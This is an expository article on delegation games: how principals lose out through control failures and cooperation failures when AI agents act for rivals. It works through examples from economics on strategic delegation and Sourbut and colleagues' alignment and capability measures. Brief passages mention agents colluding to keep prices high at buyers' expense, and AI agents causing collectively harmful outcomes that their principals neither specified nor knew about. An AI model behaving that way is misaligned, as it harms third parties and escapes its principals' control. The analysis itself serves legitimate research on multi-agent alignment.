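# Control failures and cooperation failures when rivals delegate to AI agents

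## Principals, agents and the two ways delegation goes wrong

A principal is a person, firm or state that delegates a decision to an agent, who makes it on the principal's behalf. Shareholders delegate to a manager, the seller of a house delegates to an estate agent, and people now delegate to AI systems that write their emails or drive them across town. Complications arise when several principals delegate at once and their agents interact, as when two assistants arrange a meeting for two people or two self-driving cars use the same road network.

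The principals can then lose out in two ways. An agent may fail to act on its own principal's preferences, which is a control failure. Or every agent may serve its own principal faithfully, but the agents together may still miss a jointly better outcome, which is a cooperation failure. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study both failures in one model in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, and their opening example is small enough to work through by hand.

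### Two cars and two roads

Two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger, can take either route A, the autobahn, or route B, the beachfront road. Each car's objective assigns 6 points to route A and 2 to route B, based on speed and comfort. If both cars choose the same road, they delay each other, and each loses 3 points on A or 2 points on B. That gives four possible outcomes, with car 1's score written first.

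| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

This table describes a game in the technical sense. A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. We write it as a pair $G = (S, u)$, where $S$ contains all the combinations and $u^i(s)$ is player $i$'s payoff when the players choose the combination $s$. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome. It need not be money or happiness, and for a machine it is whatever the system acts to increase.

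If car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 by also taking the autobahn and 2 by taking the beachfront. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 by following car 2 on the beachfront. The autobahn is better for car 1 either way, so it is a dominant strategy. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for car 2. Both cars therefore take the autobahn, and each gets 3.

That pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Formally, $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $t^i$,

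$$u^i(s^i, s^{-i}) \geq u^i(t^i, s^{-i}),$$

where $s^{-i}$ stands for what all the others do. The same definition covers players who randomise, with expected payoffs in place of certain ones. Nothing in it makes an equilibrium good for anybody.

To judge outcomes one needs a yardstick, and the simplest is average welfare, the players' payoffs added up and divided by their number:

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i u^i(s).$$

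At the equilibrium the cars' average welfare is 3. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, and the average is 4. Sourbut and colleagues call 4 the maximal welfare of this game, because no available outcome has a higher average. They compare it with an "ideal" welfare of 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself at the same time.

The cars don't split up because the one that goes to the beachfront drops from 3 to 2. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off, so moving one car off the autobahn is not one. If the cars can take turns, or toss a coin that both observe, each expects $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$, which is a Pareto improvement on 3. The coin has to be shared because, if each car randomises on its own with the same probability, the best they can do is take the autobahn 80% of the time. They then still pick the same road about two times in three,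 and each expects only 3.2. Even with a shared coin, something has to enforce the agreement, because the car that loses the toss would get 3 instead of 2 by taking the autobahn anyway.

If the two cars can take turns, they are in a social dilemma, where individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

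Identifying a Pareto improvement only requires knowing whether each player is better or worse off. Measuring average welfare requires assuming that a point of payoff means the same for every player, which is a large assumption when the players are people. Sourbut and colleagues use the average but say that their concepts do not depend heavily on that choice.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how far the players' interests agree, from pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too, to pure conflict, where one player's gain always means another's loss. Games in between are called mixed-motive. The two cars are in such a game, since both benefit from less congestion but each benefits more if the other is the one that leaves. Pure conflict is rare. If we look only at how each player ranks the outcomes,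 there are 144 distinct games with two players and two strategies each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of them a chance to gain together, even if only at the third's expense. So agents acting for different principals will usually have something to gain from cooperation and, unless their interests coincide entirely, some reason to hold back from it.

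### What the passengers wanted

The passengers have their own preferences over the same four outcomes, with passenger 1's payoff written first here.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The two tables together make up a delegation game, $D = (S, u, \hat{u})$. Only the agents move, and $S$ contains their strategies. The function $u$ gives the agents' payoffs, and $\hat{u}$ gives the principals'.

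Passenger 1 likes the scenic beachfront road. When car 2 takes the autobahn, passenger 1 gets 4 if car 1 takes the beachfront and 2 if it joins the traffic jam on the autobahn. But car 1's objective counts speed and comfort, so it takes the autobahn regardless. The passengers then get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. If car 1 had taken the beachfront, they would have got 4 and 6, an average of 5 and the best outcome for both. The principals' welfare regret is the gap between the highest average they could have had and the one they got, which here is 2.5.

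For these passengers, the traffic jam was a control failure rather than a cooperation failure. If car 1 had acted on its own passenger's payoffs and car 2 had stayed as it was, car 2 would still have taken the autobahn, car 1 would have taken the beachfront, and the passengers would have got 4 and 6. That would have eliminated the whole loss without any communication between the cars.

Better cooperation between the cars would have helped less. The two ways of splitting up are equally good by the cars' objectives, so a coin toss would send the wrong car to the beachfront half the time, and the passengers would then get 3 each. On average they would get 4 each, which is more than 2.5 but less than 5.

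Even in this friendly example, perfect control can leave both passengers worse off than they could be. Suppose both cars act exactly on their passengers' payoffs, with car 1 on the autobahn and car 2 on the beachfront. Each passenger gets 3, and would still get 3 if only their own car switched roads. Neither gains from switching alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, although both passengers would be better off if the cars swapped roads. The equilibrium is fragile because a car also loses nothing by switching, but two perfectly loyal agents could stay in it.

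Each kind of failure has two possible sources. Car 1 took the wrong road because its objective differed from its passenger's, which is a problem of alignment. Car 2 could also have taken the wrong road because it could not work out the best one, which would be a problem of capability. Cooperation can likewise fail because the cars are too poor at planning and communicating to share the roads, or because their objectives conflict, since they cannot both drive alone on route A. Sourbut and colleagues define a numerical measure for each of these four factors.

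### Control against cooperation

Control and cooperation can each succeed or fail independently, so there are four combinations. The table illustrates them with two assistants scheduling a meeting between their principals. Both principals want to meet, and each prefers some hours to others.

| | Cooperation works | Cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Control works** | The assistants know what their principals want and settle on an hour that suits both. | Each assistant holds out for its own principal's favourite hour, and the meeting never takes place. |
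| **Control fails** | The assistants agree at once on 7 a.m., because both favour the earliest free slot. Neither principal wanted that. | Each assistant holds out for an hour that its own principal dislikes, and the meeting never takes place. |

The two cells on the right look identical to an outside observer because no meeting happens in either. Telling them apart requires knowing what the principals wanted, which is why a delegation game needs two sets of payoffs. The bottom left cell is the easiest to overlook because the agents deal with each other smoothly and only the principals are unhappy.

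In this table, "works" means works for the parties involved. If two sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high, they serve the sellers but harm the buyers. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of making AI systems better at cooperation.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, described an agency relationship as one party acting for, or representing, another in a particular range of decisions. His examples included employer and employee, and the state and the governed. Mitnick, in *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, credits Ross and himself with originating the theory independently in the same year, Ross in an economic version and Mitnick in an institutional one. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs and connected them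 to the separation of ownership and control in companies. Researchers in this tradition study how a principal can get an agent to act as the principal wishes when the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot fully observe it.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that the principal-agent vocabulary transfers naturally to AI: interests may diverge, the principal cannot see everything the agent does, and monitoring reduces the resulting loss but does not eliminate it. One difference, according to the paper, is that an AI agent may keep learning after it receives its authority, so by the time it acts it may differ somewhat from the agent the principal chose.

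The economic literature mostly deals with one principal and one agent. For AI, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposed terms that give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. Single/single delegation is from one human stakeholder to one AI system, single/multi from one stakeholder to several systems, multi/single from several stakeholders to one system, and multi/multi from several stakeholders to several systems. A "single stakeholder" may be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

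They don't expect single/single delegation to last long. Outsiders will want to share control of any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, so there will be more than one stakeholder. The number of systems will also grow, because the creators have a financial reason to sell copies and rival groups have reasons to build their own. As a historical analogy, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to algorithmic trading systems used by competing parties. A delegation game is a special case of multi/multi delegation in which each principal has its own agent.

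Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a human and the machine that serves it a "vertical" coordination problem, because one side's preferences have priority. They call coordination among several principals whose preferences all count "horizontal". Alignment research works on the vertical problem, and when it succeeds, the human and the machine have a pure common interest. Cooperative AI, the field they set out to define, is the study of how players can do better together, taking their preferences as given. In Sourbut and colleagues' diagram of the two cars, vertical arrows stand for control and horizontal arrows for cooperation.

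Their model assumes that each principal has exactly one agent and delegates to it completely, so the principal cannot take back control, as a passenger might by grabbing the wheel. Delegation that complete is still unusual in research on people who work with AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in multi-party negotiation, cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments, only a small subset of which involved any structured handover of decision authority. The model also takes the agents as given and leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. A principal who expects to face a rival's agent has good reason to pick its own with that rival in mind, a choice that economists have studied since the 1980s as strategic delegation.

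## Economic theory: why a rival may choose an agent that does not share its goals

A principal usually wants an agent that shares its goals. In strategic delegation, it may prefer an agent with different goals, because that agent can lead a rival to respond in a way that is better for the principal.

### Schelling's hired agents

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described two ways a bargaining agent can commit its principal to a position. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, or bring in an agent with incentives of its own. In his example of the second, a car insurer's threat to sue after an accident is more convincing than a motorist's, because the insurer has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Schelling also thought a rational player might do well to choose irrational agents, such as the thugs and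 sadists whom extortionists use to collect their money.

He included a small game to show the logic. Column moves first, choosing left or right, and Row then chooses up or down. Each cell gives the payoffs to Row, Column and an agent whom Row could appoint, in that order.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's side plays up** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| **Row's side plays down** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

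If Row moves for itself, it plays up when Column plays left and down when Column plays right. Column foresees this and plays right, so Column gets 5 and Row gets 1. But the agent prefers up whatever Column does. If Row irrevocably hands the move to the agent, Column can expect 3 from left and 2 from right, so it plays left and Row gets 5. Row would still keep 3 if it had to fund the agent's payoff of 2 out of its own.

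Row and the agent disagree only about how to respond when Column plays right, and Column no longer plays right once the agent is in charge. Row therefore benefits from the agent's different preferences, and the agent never makes the move Row would have objected to.

### Firms that compete on quantity

Economists took this idea into the theory of the firm in the 1980s. Vickers, in 1985, considered owners who reward their managers for output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, used sales revenue in place of output. In their model two owners, who care only about profit, choose their managers' contracts at the same time. The managers then compete, each knowing both contracts. Manager $i$ maximises

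$$O_i = \alpha_i \pi_i + (1 - \alpha_i) S_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the firm's profit, $S_i$ is its sales revenue and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the owner puts on profit. A manager with $\alpha_i = 1$ has exactly the owner's goal.

Suppose that two firms make the same product at a unit cost of 10, and that the market price is 40 minus the total quantity they produce. The most that any buyer would pay is then 30 above unit cost. Each firm chooses its quantity without seeing the other's choice, which economists call Cournot competition. Firm 1's profit is $(30 - q_1 - q_2)\,q_1$, which is highest when

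$$q_1 = \frac{30 - q_2}{2}.$$

The more one firm produces, the less the other wants to produce. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 10, the price is 20 and each firm earns 100.

Now let the contracts include sales. Revenue is $p q_1$ and profit is $(p - 10)\,q_1$, so manager 1's objective comes to $(p - 10\alpha_1)\,q_1$. The manager acts as if unit cost were $10\alpha_1$. Call the difference between the real cost and this imagined cost $d_1$. (A bonus of $d_1$ for each unit of output, as in Vickers's version, would affect the manager's choice in the same way.) Manager 1 now produces $(30 + d_1 - q_2)/2$, manager 2 does the equivalent, and solving the two equations together gives

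$$q_1 = \frac{30 + 2d_1 - d_2}{3}, \qquad p - 10 = \frac{30 - d_1 - d_2}{3}.$$

Owner 1's real profit is the product of these two expressions. Setting its derivative with respect to $d_1$ to zero gives the owner's best choice of manager:

$$d_1 = \frac{30 - d_2}{4}.$$

If owner 2 keeps a profit-maximising manager, $d_2$ is 0 and owner 1 does best with $d_1 = 7.5$. Firm 1 then produces 15, firm 2 cuts back to 7.5, and the price is 17.50. Firm 1 earns 112.5 and firm 2 earns 56.25. Firm 1 produces more than 11.25, which would be its most profitable response to firm 2's output of 7.5. Its owner still gains, because firm 2 would not have cut back so far against a less aggressive manager.

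But owner 2 has the same option. Its best response to 7.5 is a manager with $d_2 = 5.625$, owner 1's best response to that is about 6.1, and so on until neither owner wants to change. That happens when $d = (30 - d)/4$, so $d = 6$. Each manager acts as if unit cost were 6 lower than it is, because the contract puts a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on sales. Each firm produces 12, the price is 16, and each owner earns $6 \times 12 = 72$.

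If the owners could choose only between a profit-maximising manager and this aggressive one, their profits would be as follows, with owner 1's first.

| | Owner 2 appoints a profit maximiser | Owner 2 appoints an aggressive manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 appoints a profit maximiser** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **Owner 1 appoints an aggressive manager** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Appointing the aggressive manager is each owner's dominant strategy, so both end up with 72 instead of 100.

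Buyers gain from it because they get 24 units instead of 20 and pay 16 for each instead of 20. Their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, rises from 200 to 288. That gain of 88 is larger than the two owners' combined loss of 56. Fershtman and Judd found a further gain when the firms' costs differ, because the lower-cost producer's share of the market grows.

The distortion depends on having a few rivals. A monopolist has nobody to influence, so it wants a manager who maximises profit, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the contracts also approach pure profit maximisation as the number of firms grows without limit. In the example, the imagined reduction in cost is still 6 with three firms, but it falls to about 2.7 with ten and 0.3 with a hundred. Owners also distort the contracts less if they write them before knowing their costs, unless the firms' costs tend to move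 together.

Governments can also act as principals in this way. Fershtman and Judd point to work by Brander and Spencer in which a government changes its own firms' incentives to influence how a foreign government and its firms behave.

### Firms that compete on price

The owners' choice reverses when the firms sell differentiated products, such as two brands of coffee, and compete on price. When one firm raises its price, the other wants to raise its price too. An owner therefore wants a manager who will set a higher price than a profit maximiser would.

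Keep the unit cost at 10, and suppose that each firm sells 43 units, minus twice its own price, plus the other firm's price. A profit-maximising manager who expects the rival to charge $p_2$ sets

$$p_1 = \frac{63 + p_2}{4}.$$

With two such managers, both prices are 21 and each firm earns 242. If the owners can choose contracts, each appoints a manager who acts as if unit cost were 11.50. Both prices rise to 22, and each firm earns 252. In Fershtman and Judd's notation, the contract puts a weight of 1.15 on profit and −0.15 on sales, so the owner penalizes the manager for selling more.

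If only one owner softens its manager, the rival gets most of the benefit. That owner earns about 243.1, while the rival, still run by a profit maximiser, earns about 250.7. Both owners soften their managers anyway, because each earns slightly more by doing so, whatever the other does. This time buyers are worse off because they pay more.

*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) also finds that the effect of delegation reverses with the type of competition, moving quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if more of one side's action makes the other side want less of its own, as with quantities here, and strategic complements if it makes the other side want more, as with prices. A principal therefore needs to know which kind of game it is in to tell whether an aggressive or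 a gentle agent would help.

### What the rival has to know

All of this requires the rival to respond to the agent's actual incentives. Suppose that firm 2 expects firm 1's aggressive manager to produce 15 and so produces 7.5, but cannot see the manager's contract. Owner 1 could then tell its manager to maximise profit instead. The manager would produce 11.25, and the owner would earn about 126.6 instead of 112.5. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to cut back. The outcome with two aggressive managers is unstable for the same reason. Against a rival producing 12, an owner earns 81 by secretly switching to profit maximisation and only 72 by keeping the contract. When neither side can see the other's contract, the firms go back to producing 10 each.

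A public contract has the same weakness if the owner can renegotiate it in private once the rival has committed itself. So the instructions must be both visible and hard to change, as Schelling required of a bargaining agent's instructions. Fershtman and Judd defend both assumptions for managers. They expect contracts to last a long time and managers who meet repeatedly to learn each other's incentives. Each owner also wants its own manager's contract to be known, because rivals cannot respond to a contract they don't know about.

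Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a secret contract cannot commit anyone if both the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. But he thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, he argues, terms that the principal adopts only to motivate the agent or to share risk may also commit the agent credibly against outsiders. His objection therefore rules out distorting a contract in secret purely to impress a rival, but not all commitment through secret contracts.

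Some evidence from executive pay suggests that disclosure matters. Bloomfield, in a University of Chicago dissertation, found that pay based on revenue was more common where a commitment to aggressive competition would be more valuable, but only where firms credibly disclosed their executives' pay. Firms also seemed to adjust their production to rivals' disclosed contracts. He found nothing similar for undisclosed contracts. He calls the evidence on rivals' responses descriptive, so it fits the theory but does not establish that disclosure caused the responses.

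Even with public contracts, the result depends on which contracts the owners can write. If demand were certain and an owner could order its manager to produce 10 units, the rival would gain nothing from an aggressive manager, because a manager under a fixed order wouldn't cut output in response. Fershtman and Judd accept that producing 10 each would then be an equilibrium again, alongside the one with aggressive managers. They answer that real owners face uncertain demand and want managers who can react to it, though this flexibility also lets the rival influence what the manager does.

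Public contracts can also support full cooperation. According to *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991), when everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's plan is still its best choice at every later stage. In the example of the two quantity-setting firms, producing 7.5 units each is Pareto optimal for the owners and gives each of them 112.5. Reaching that outcome requires a wider range of contracts than those that only mix profit and sales, which leave each owner with 72.

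A bonus with a threshold shows how such a contract could work, though it doesn't prove uniqueness. Suppose each manager gets a fixed bonus if the firm's profit reaches 112.5 and nothing otherwise. When the rival produces 7.5, a profit-maximising manager would expand to 11.25, but a manager on this contract gets the same bonus at 7.5 and has no reason to expand. If the rival produces more than about 8.8, the manager can't earn the bonus at any output and loses nothing by flooding the market. That risk gives the rival's owner a reason not to appoint a greedier manager. The contract supports cooperation because the manager, unlike the owner, doesn't care about profit above the threshold.

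Cooperation between the owners is a cartel from their customers' point of view. Buyers would pay 25 under this arrangement, more than under any other outcome of the quantity example.

### Learning algorithms in place of managers

When the agents are learning algorithms, the rival may not need to see any contract. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied whether users should tell their own learning agents the truth. Each user enters parameters, such as production costs, into an agent that then plays a game many times on the user's behalf. The agents minimise regret, meaning that over time each does about as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight.

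In the quantity game, users generally should not report their true costs to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan's example uses different units, but its numbers match those above after rescaling. A user who alone understates its cost raises its payoff from 100 to 112.5, but when both users choose their best reports, each gets 72. The rival's agent never sees the false report, but it adjusts to how the misinformed agent plays, which has the same effect as reading a contract. The instructions still need to be stable, because users have to leave their reports in place while the agents learn.

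Misreporting can also leave both users better off than telling the truth. In another of their games, one user has a dominant action and gets a payoff of 2 when both users report truthfully. By exaggerating the value of one outcome, this user gets its agent to play its inferior action half the time. The second agent adapts in a way that benefits the first user, whose payoff approaches 3.5 as the exaggeration grows. The second user then gains by misreporting too. The first agent ends up playing the inferior action almost all the time, and the two users' payoffs approach 3 and 4.

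A principal can also keep the agent's goal intact and change how fast the agent learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose algorithms correctly follow their own firm's profits. Each algorithm adjusts the probability of charging a high price rather than a low one, and each owner chooses only its algorithm's learning rate. The low price is dominant, so both firms always end up charging it, but they also earn profits before they get there.

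In their numerical example, each firm gets 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts gets 9, and the firm it undercuts gets −3. Switching to the low price therefore gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one, so an algorithm that moves quickly to the low price makes its rival's algorithm move there faster too, which ends the profitable period early. When both firms start with a 90% probability of charging the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, an owner's best learning rate is about 0.91. If both owners choose their rates, the calculations point to an equilibrium with both at about 0.48. When the payoffs make the prices strategic substitutes, the effect reverses and each owner always wants a faster algorithm.

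For payoffs like those in the example, an owner may prefer an agent that shares its goal but is slow to find its best response. In the terms used for the two cars, the owner has chosen lower capability rather than lower alignment. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist for certain payoffs and starting points, but their model has only two firms and two prices, so it does not show how common deliberate slowness would be.

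AI agents may also meet the requirement that instructions be hard to change. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes delegation to autonomous agents as behavioural commitment, because people who have delegated cannot change course while the game is under way. Whether rivals can see the instructions is a separate question. A principal who can privately rewrite its agent's instructions faces the same problem as the owner with a secret contract. Theorists have also studied agents that read each other's code, which would make the instructions visible.

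### When the principal chose the misalignment

Someone who examined only the managers in the quantity game would find two misaligned agents. Each acts as if unit cost were 4 when it is 10, and each owner earns 72 instead of the 100 it would earn if both managers maximised profit. This is a control failure, yet neither owner would replace its manager, because an owner who alone switched to a profit-maximising manager would earn only 64. The managers are misaligned because the owners could not agree to appoint loyal ones. A binding agreement to do so would help the owners, but a better method of aligning managers would not, because they could have appointed loyal managers from the start.

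In the price game the misaligned managers aren't even a problem for their owners. Replacing both with profit maximisers would cost each owner 10.

Research on AI agents more often treats an agent's divergence from its principal as an accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses agents that act for principals with divergent interests and produce collectively harmful results. It says the main difference from human markets is that an agent's behaviour can cause the failure even if its principal neither specified that behaviour nor knew about it. In Fershtman and Judd's model, by contrast, the owner writes the distortion into the contract, but the behaviour could look the same from outside. An AI agent that bargains too hard may have misread its instructions, or its principal may have wanted the other side to face a hard bargainer.

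Both origins can be present in one contract. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who hires an intermediary to deal with a buyer. The contract has to motivate the intermediary and also give the seller an advantage over the buyer. If the intermediary then departs from what the seller would have done, the seller may have been unable to prevent part of the departure and may have arranged another part to influence the buyer.

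## A formal split of the principals' loss into control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues measure both how far agents' goals differ from their principals' and how poorly the agents cooperate, in order to tell how much each contributes to the principals' loss. They study agents that are already in place, whether their principals chose them to influence a rival or misjudged them. They define four measures from the agents' payoffs $u$ and the principals' payoffs $\hat{u}$ in a delegation game, then prove an upper bound on the principals' welfare regret in terms of these measures.

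### Removing the scale from preferences

A comparison of car 1's preferences with its passenger's has to ignore the starting point and scale of their payoffs. If every number in car 1's payoff table were ten times larger, or 100 points higher, the car would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. Two payoff functions $u$ and $u'$ represent the same preferences exactly when $u = au' + b$ for some positive $a$ and some $b$. Subtracting one payoff table from the other is therefore not a good comparison, because the result changes with the starting point and scale of each table.

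Sourbut and colleagues remove them by subtracting a constant from each player's payoffs and dividing by their overall size:

$$u_\nu = \frac{u - c(u)}{m(u - c(u))}.$$

In their simulations, $c(u)$ is the player's mean payoff across all outcomes, and $m$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. (A player who is indifferent between all outcomes gets a normalised payoff of zero everywhere.)

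Car 1's payoffs, row by row through the table, are 3, 6, 2 and 0, and their mean is 2.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, which have a norm of 4.33. Dividing by the norm gives 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. The same steps turn passenger 1's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 into −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 0.

The denominator is the player's magnitude, written $m^i$ for agent $i$ and $\hat{m}^i$ for its principal. It is 4.33 for car 1 and 1.41 for passenger 1. Magnitudes don't affect an individual player's preferences, but they do affect the sum of payoffs across players.

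### Measuring control

Individual alignment is one minus half the distance between the normalised payoffs of the agent and its principal:

$$\mathrm{IA}^i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(\hat{u}^i_\nu - u^i_\nu).$$

It is 1 when their preferences are identical and 0 when they are exactly opposite. With mean-centring and the Euclidean norm, it depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of payoffs:

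$$\mathrm{IA}^i = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

Car 1's payoffs have a correlation of −0.16 with its passenger's, so its individual alignment is 0.24. Car 2's correlation is 0.98, and its individual alignment is 0.90. An agent whose payoffs are uncorrelated with its principal's scores 0.29, not the 0.5 a reader might expect. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) studies how people's objectives relate to those of whoever controls a decision that affects them, and it uses the correlation itself as its measure of alignment.

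The choice of norm affects the score. In a worked example, Sourbut and colleagues replace the Euclidean norm with the largest single difference between the payoffs because it gives simpler numbers. The two cars then score 1/3 and 5/6. They don't recommend this norm in general. Under it, normalised payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 are as far from 1, 1 and −1 as from their true opposite, 1, 0 and −1. The Euclidean norm gives the maximum distance only to the true opposite.

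The measure also counts every outcome, including those that the agents would never bring about. If it counted only equilibria, it would partly measure capability, because which outcomes are equilibria depends on how capable the agents are. But counting every outcome can lower an agent's score for a disagreement that helps its principal. In Schelling's small game, the agent whom Row could appoint has an individual alignment of 0.60, although its disagreement with Row about how to respond to "right" is why Row benefits from appointing it.

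Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own goals, whatever they are. Hold fixed what the others do, and let $u^i_{\min}$ and $u^i_{\max}$ be the worst and best payoffs that agent $i$ could then get. Its individual capability is $\mathrm{IC}^i = 1 - \epsilon^i$, where $\epsilon^i$ is the smallest number for which

$$u^i(\sigma) \geq u^i_{\min} + (1 - \epsilon^i)(u^i_{\max} - u^i_{\min}).$$

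Here $\sigma$ is what the agents actually do, which may involve randomising. When car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 if it joins car 2 and 2 if it goes to the beachfront. Joining scores 1, going to the beachfront scores 0, and tossing a coin between them scores 0.5. Passenger 1 wanted the beachfront, so in this example the more capable car serves its passenger worse.

### Measuring cooperation

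Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent whose only goal is the agents' total welfare. The imaginary agent's payoffs are

$$\mu^w = \frac{\sum_i (u^i - c^i)}{\sum_i m^i},$$

where $c^i$ is the constant subtracted from agent $i$'s payoffs, and collective alignment is

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m^i}{\sum_j m^j}\, m(\mu^w - u^i_\nu).$$

Agents with larger magnitudes get more weight because their disagreement has more effect on the total. Collective alignment is 1 if all agents have the same preferences and 0 if their centred payoffs cancel out at every outcome, as in a game of pure conflict. For two agents of equal magnitude, the formula reduces to the one for individual alignment, except that $\rho$ is now the correlation between the agents. The two cars have a correlation of 0.15 and a collective alignment of 0.35.

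Conflicting goals limit how good the best available outcome can be. If $w_\star$ is the agents' maximal welfare and $w_+$ their ideal welfare, in which each gets its favourite outcome at once, then

$$w_+ - w_\star \leq \frac{K \sum_i m^i}{n}(1 - \mathrm{CA}).$$

The constant $K$ converts the distance between two lists of payoffs into a limit on how far the lists can differ at any one outcome. For the Euclidean norm, $K$ can be 1. For the cars, the ideal of 6 exceeds the maximum of 4 by 2, which is within the formula's limit of 2.83. The same inequality holds for the principals when their payoffs replace the agents'.

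Collective capability measures how much of the available gain the agents achieve. It builds on the price of anarchy, a concept that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999 to compare the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium. Let $w_0$ be average welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium and $w_\epsilon$ average welfare in the worst outcome that could arise if every agent responds to the others as well as its individual capability allows. Agents with collective capability $\mathrm{CC}$ achieve at least

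$$w(\sigma) \geq w_\epsilon + \mathrm{CC} \cdot (w_\star - w_0).$$

For the cars, $w_\star$ is 4, and both $w_\epsilon$ and $w_0$ are 3 as long as each car gets at least 80% of the way to its best response. Meeting on the autobahn therefore gives a collective capability of 0, and sharing a coin toss gives 1. Randomising separately earns the cars 3.2 at best, which gives 0.2.

The definition does not specify how the agents cooperate. They might communicate, make commitments, follow norms or rely on an institution. Sourbut and colleagues considered building these possibilities into the game, so that a car with access to a shared coin would have extra strategies such as "take the autobahn on heads". They rejected this because it would conflate the degree of conflict between the agents' goals with how well the agents handle it.

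The two capability measures are compatible only if individual capability describes the agents acting alone and collective capability describes the same agents acting together. Otherwise, the formula for individual capability would give a perfect cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma a score of 0, because cooperating is the worst response to whatever the other agent does. Sourbut and colleagues follow this reading when they estimate both measures from data.

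They also prove that the four measures are independent. If you fix any three, you can find a game in which the fourth takes any value you choose between 0 and 1, so no measure can be deduced from the other three. The proof doesn't show whether changing the agents in a particular game can change one measure without changing the others.

### The limit on the principals' loss

The main result, Theorem 1, combines these pieces. Let $\hat{w}_\star$ be the principals' highest possible average payoff and $\hat{w}(\sigma)$ the one they get. Their welfare regret satisfies

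$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w}(\sigma) \leq \underbrace{\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i(1 - \mathrm{IA}^i)}_{\text{control}} + \underbrace{r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - \mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big]}_{\text{cooperation}} + \underbrace{R(\sigma)}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

The labels are a simplification, since individual capability is a matter of control but enters through $w_\epsilon$ in the middle term.

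The proof replaces each principal's normalised payoffs with its agent's at two outcomes, the principals' best one and the actual one. At each outcome, the resulting error is at most $K$ times the distance between the two sets of payoffs, which is $2(1 - \mathrm{IA}^i)$. Adding the two error bounds and multiplying by $\hat{m}^i$ to return to the principal's own scale gives the control term, $4K\hat{m}^i(1 - \mathrm{IA}^i)$. It is zero if every agent shares its principal's preferences.

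The remaining loss is measured by the agents' payoffs, but each agent's share has to be converted to its principal's scale by the ratio $r^i = \hat{m}^i / m^i$. If all the ratios are equal, this multiplies the agents' average loss by a single number. That average loss has two parts. Agents who respond imperfectly to one another can end up below the worst Nash equilibrium (the gap $w_0 - w_\epsilon$), and agents who don't cooperate fully miss some of the gain from $w_0$ to $w_\star$.

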